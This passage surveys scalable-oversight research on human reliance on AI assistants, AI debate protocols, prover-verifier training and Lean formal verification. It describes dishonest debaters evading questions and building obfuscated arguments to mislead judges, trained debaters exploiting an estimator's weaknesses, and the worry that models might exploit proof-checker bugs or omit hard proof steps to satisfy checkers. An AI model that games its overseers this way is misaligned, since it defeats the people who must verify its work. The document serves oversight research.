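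*Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), a talk about research at Google DeepMind, describes over-trust and under-trust as two ways to misuse an assistant. People over-trust the assistant if they do worse with it than without it on the cases it gets wrong. They under-trust it if they still make mistakes on the cases it gets right.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate, and different groups saw different parts of an AI assistant's work. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

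Without help, raters were correct on 71.3% of the sentences that the assistant got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. When they saw only its search results and quoted evidence, the figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they were correct on 86% of the sentences it got right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters on those it got wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

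In a later round, after more practice, the raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

For a proof, the nearest thing to quoted evidence is probably a counterexample or the exact statement of a cited theorem. A critic could show the marker a counterexample, such as 6 and 2 × 3, and let the marker judge the proof. This design seems sensible, but these raters were checking facts, so their results support it only indirectly.

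Deferring to an assistant can also improve people's judgments. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, people caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations and gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones they followed. The assistant alone outperformed unassisted people on every requirement they had to check, so they could gain a lot by following it. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT also outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

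### Whether tone can be a trustworthy sign

People who know little about a subject can sometimes tell whether to trust an expert from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, includes the question of whether AI models give similar signs. It suggests that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, might help to find them.

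To measure how well crispness predicts that a model's critique is right (its cue validity), researchers could collect critiques from that model that they know to be right or wrong, have readers rate how crisp each one is, and count how often the crisp ones are right. The result may change with further training, because training on reviewers' approval can make wrong critiques crisp, just as it can make wrong proofs polished. A sign of correctness inside the model might stay reliable for longer, because reviewers can't see it and so can't directly reward it.

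Jain and colleagues calculated their confidence score by running the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measuring how often its usable answers agreed, rather than by judging its tone. The score was fairly well calibrated, but raters who saw it beside the verdict still over-relied on the assistant.

The score was more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote of unassisted raters. This combination was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the human majority alone. Showing the raters the quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

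### Debating the proof about 6

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The debaters are meant to narrow their disagreement until the judge has only one small point to settle. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes rules they developed at OpenAI in 2019, using people as the debaters. In each round, each debater makes an argument of two to four claims and then objects to parts of the other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

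Suppose one debater, Alice, defends the faulty proof and another, Bob, attacks it. Alice divides the proof into three claims: 6 divides n × n, a number that divides a product divides one of its factors, and therefore 6 divides n. Bob objects only to the second. If Alice concedes, she admits that the rule her argument uses is false. If she challenges him, the next round is about the rule alone, and Bob offers 6 and 2 × 3 as a counterexample. The judge then has to decide only whether 6 divides 2 × 3 and whether it divides 2 or 3, so the proof's neat layout, confident wording and author's name no longer matter.

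Alice's best defence is to be vague. She could say that by "a number" she meant a prime number. Barnes and colleagues deal with this by cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice from the moment she made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of her argument Bob attacked later. Bob asks it whether "a number" includes 6. If the copy says yes, the counterexample disproves the rule. If it says no, the rule doesn't apply to 6 and the proof can't use it.

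The researchers developed the rules in response to debates that went badly. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 minutes.

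In the early, free-form debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. Judges struggled to track which objections had been answered, and each debater often just repeated the most compelling part of their case. A judge can then easily end up comparing how compelling the two sides sound. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not choose reliably.

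More structured rules stopped some of the evasion but made ambiguity a bigger problem, because debaters had only 250 characters per argument. Cross-examination seemed to help. The trials were informal and their rules kept changing, so they are good evidence that certain tricks work but only weak evidence that the remedies do. UK AISI lists retesting cross-examination among its open questions, since more recent human experiments haven't used it.

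Barnes and colleagues chose physics partly because they were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics. Ordinary written proofs fall somewhere between formal mathematics and physics, because they leave out warrants and use words loosely.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could win the debate about 6 because he knew where the flaw was. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build a large argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

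Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number known not to be prime but extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the argument looks so different from an honest one. But they found they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

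Checking random steps helps little with a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, valid proof. The judge can't distinguish the two cases by the content of the argument, but can still notice which debater sounds more confident.

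### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by making Bob's job easier. He no longer has to find the flaw. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right.
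4. The judge checks whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with the one he gave the original claim. The claim Alice picked then becomes the subject of the next round.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains points if Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she named and loses points if they aren't.

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of the two claims a 50% chance. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't tell which probability is too high. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that in such cases her guesses will be no better than chance, and lying will earn her almost nothing on average.

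But Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one. In a comment on that explanation, Barnes objected that this rules out any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in how they defined stability, but the difficulty for proofs seems to remain. Suppose that all 100 steps of a proof are valid and Bob gives each one a 99% chance. If he treats them as independent, the chance that they are all valid is

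0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Bob is wrong by only one percentage point on each step, but he makes a valid proof look more likely to be invalid than valid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety because the protocol rejects unstable arguments, but a marker that worked this way would reject more valid proofs.

Independent evidence can make an argument stable. The claim about 6 has one proof that uses the primes 2 and 3 and another that uses remainders, so doubt about either proof needn't cast much doubt on the claim. But having two proofs of the theorem doesn't help a judge decide whether a particular student's proof is valid.

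Few experiments have tested this protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both roles on reading-comprehension questions, using a language model with only about a billion parameters. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou think the problem goes beyond the model's size, because training may be unable to find a good strategy even when one exists. That may be right, but a model this small might also be unable to break up a claim sensibly. Testing the protocol with people is another of UK AISI's open questions.

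### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

Every debate still relies on human judgment at the end, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes "good human input" among its conditions. If people tend to accept false rules that resemble famous theorems, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards one of those rules.

One proposed remedy lets Bob overrule the judge on a small share of all questions, say 2%. Before the debate, he chooses which kinds of question he thinks people will get wrong, and he may replace the judge's answers to those. If people's mistakes all fall within that 2%, Bob can correct every one of them without anyone else knowing where they are.

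He can also abuse the right, for instance by overruling the judge on whether 3 is prime, which would make the valid proof about 6 fail. Alice can therefore win only if her case still holds without any given 2% of the answers, and a proof that depends on every step may not. As with the stability condition, she may need a second proof.

It is also unclear which questions the 2% should refer to. An error rate measured on ordinary student work is a poor guide to the error rate on questions that two trained debaters would bring to a judge. If Alice has learned which false rules people accept, those rules will come up much more often in debates than in homework.

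### Solutions written for a checker

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and another, usually weaker, checks them. Kirchner and colleagues made a model's mathematical solutions easier to check this way in 2024, but the model got fewer answers right than it did when trained for correctness alone.

A model that learned to satisfy a hasty checker might leave out the difficult part of a proof, as the faulty proof about 6 does. Training should reward solutions that help the checker accept valid work and reject invalid work. This requires many convincing wrong solutions with reliable labels.

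### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

Of these methods, formal checking does the most to keep a proof's presentation from affecting the verdict. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean is both a language for writing such proofs and the software that checks them.

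In Lean, an author who uses a rule must prove it or cite a proof. The false rule about products has no proof, so Lean would reject the step. The author could call the rule "clearly" true in a comment, but Lean ignores comments. With 3 in place of 6, the author could cite Euclid's lemma and Lean would accept the step.

However, Lean checks the formal version, not the text the student wrote. Someone has to translate the text into Lean, and a language model doing this might repair the faulty proof. Lean's approval would then show that the theorem is true but not that the student's argument was valid.

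This matters less when the proof is written in Lean from the start. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take 197 days.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

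- **The statement is right.** Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
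- **The proof is valid.** Several separately written programs checked the exported proof and accepted it.

The list came from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from nine days earlier about how far to trust AI-written Lean code. It gives the example of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Nobody had yet run such tests on them systematically. The phrase "checked in Lean" can therefore become a cue itself, if readers take it as a sign of validity without asking what was checked.

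The last of the four checks matters because the checking software can have bugs. Lean relies on a small trusted program called the kernel, and Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in it in 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one try without being asked to. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability. It was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

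Computers can do most of the work for three of the checks. The first, whether the statement is right, needs people, but they only have to understand one short statement and the definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the machine checks and explained why the formal statements mean what mathematicians intended.

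Understanding the proof is taking longer. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's draft of a readable version was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Mathematicians could be sure the proof was valid before they could follow it, so how it read can't have influenced the verdict.

### Proving the wrong statement

A valid formal proof doesn't help if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose someone formalises the claim about 6 but puts "for any whole number n" in the wrong place. The result is "If 6 divides the square of every whole number, then 6 divides every whole number." This is true only because the condition is false, since 6 doesn't divide 1². Lean would accept a proof of it, and also of the same statement about 12, even though the intended claim is false for 12.

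Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LEAN-GAP* when they translated exercises from a graduate algebra textbook into Lean statements, without proofs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could retry after an error message, produced at least one statement that compiled for 95.5% of the book's 1,966 exercises. But when Claude Opus 4.7 compared the agent's files with the original exercises, it judged only 51.2% of the files faithful and another 38.4% partly faithful.

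Those two figures are rough, because Lee and colleagues didn't calibrate the model's judgments against experts'. Judging whether a formal statement matches an exercise is also prone to substitution, since a statement with the right symbols in roughly the right order looks faithful. They therefore had at least two people check each statement for the 430 exercises in their published collection, and found this the slowest and most subtle part of the project.

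People made mistakes too. One exercise uses the rule that to invert a product of several elements, you invert each one and reverse their order. A hand-written translation left out the reversal, and Claude Opus 4.7 detected the error.

In another case, the textbook was at fault. The exercise includes the claim that, for an odd prime p, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 when divided by pⁿ. The book allows n = 1, although the exponent is then not an integer. In Lean, 1 − 2 equals 0 for natural numbers, so for p = 3 and n = 1 the expression becomes 4¹ = 4, which does leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. The formal statement is therefore false. The AI system Aristotle found this counterexample, and the researchers added the condition that n is at least 2.

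Both of these mistakes made the statement false, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually have got stuck. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Lee and colleagues searched for several signs of this, such as a condition replaced by the word "True" or a central concept defined so that it always holds, both of which Lean accepts.

The Riemann hypothesis was much safer in this respect because experts had examined its formal statement before the proof existed. A new theorem usually needs a new formal statement, and perhaps new definitions, which few people may have read closely.

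### Reasoning that Lean cannot yet check

Some mathematics is hard to formalise because Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, lacks the necessary concepts. All six AI systems that Lee and colleagues tested failed on sixty of the textbook exercises, mostly in the advanced chapters, and the researchers attribute this to gaps in Mathlib. Geometry was also difficult. Several exercises are about constructing a regular 17-sided polygon with a straightedge and compass, which would take a lot of work to express properly in Lean.

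These gaps should shrink as people and AI systems add to the library. Outside mathematics, the important words often have no exact definition. Before Lean could check that a research proposal is promising or a medical plan is sensible, someone would have to define "promising" or "sensible" precisely. A person would then have to judge whether the definition captured the intended meaning, which may be as hard as judging the proposal or plan itself.

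Experts also know many things they can't set out step by step. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with an argument whose every step a layperson could check. An expert's confidence may rest on years of seeing which approaches work, and there may be no list of steps to give to a debater or to Lean.
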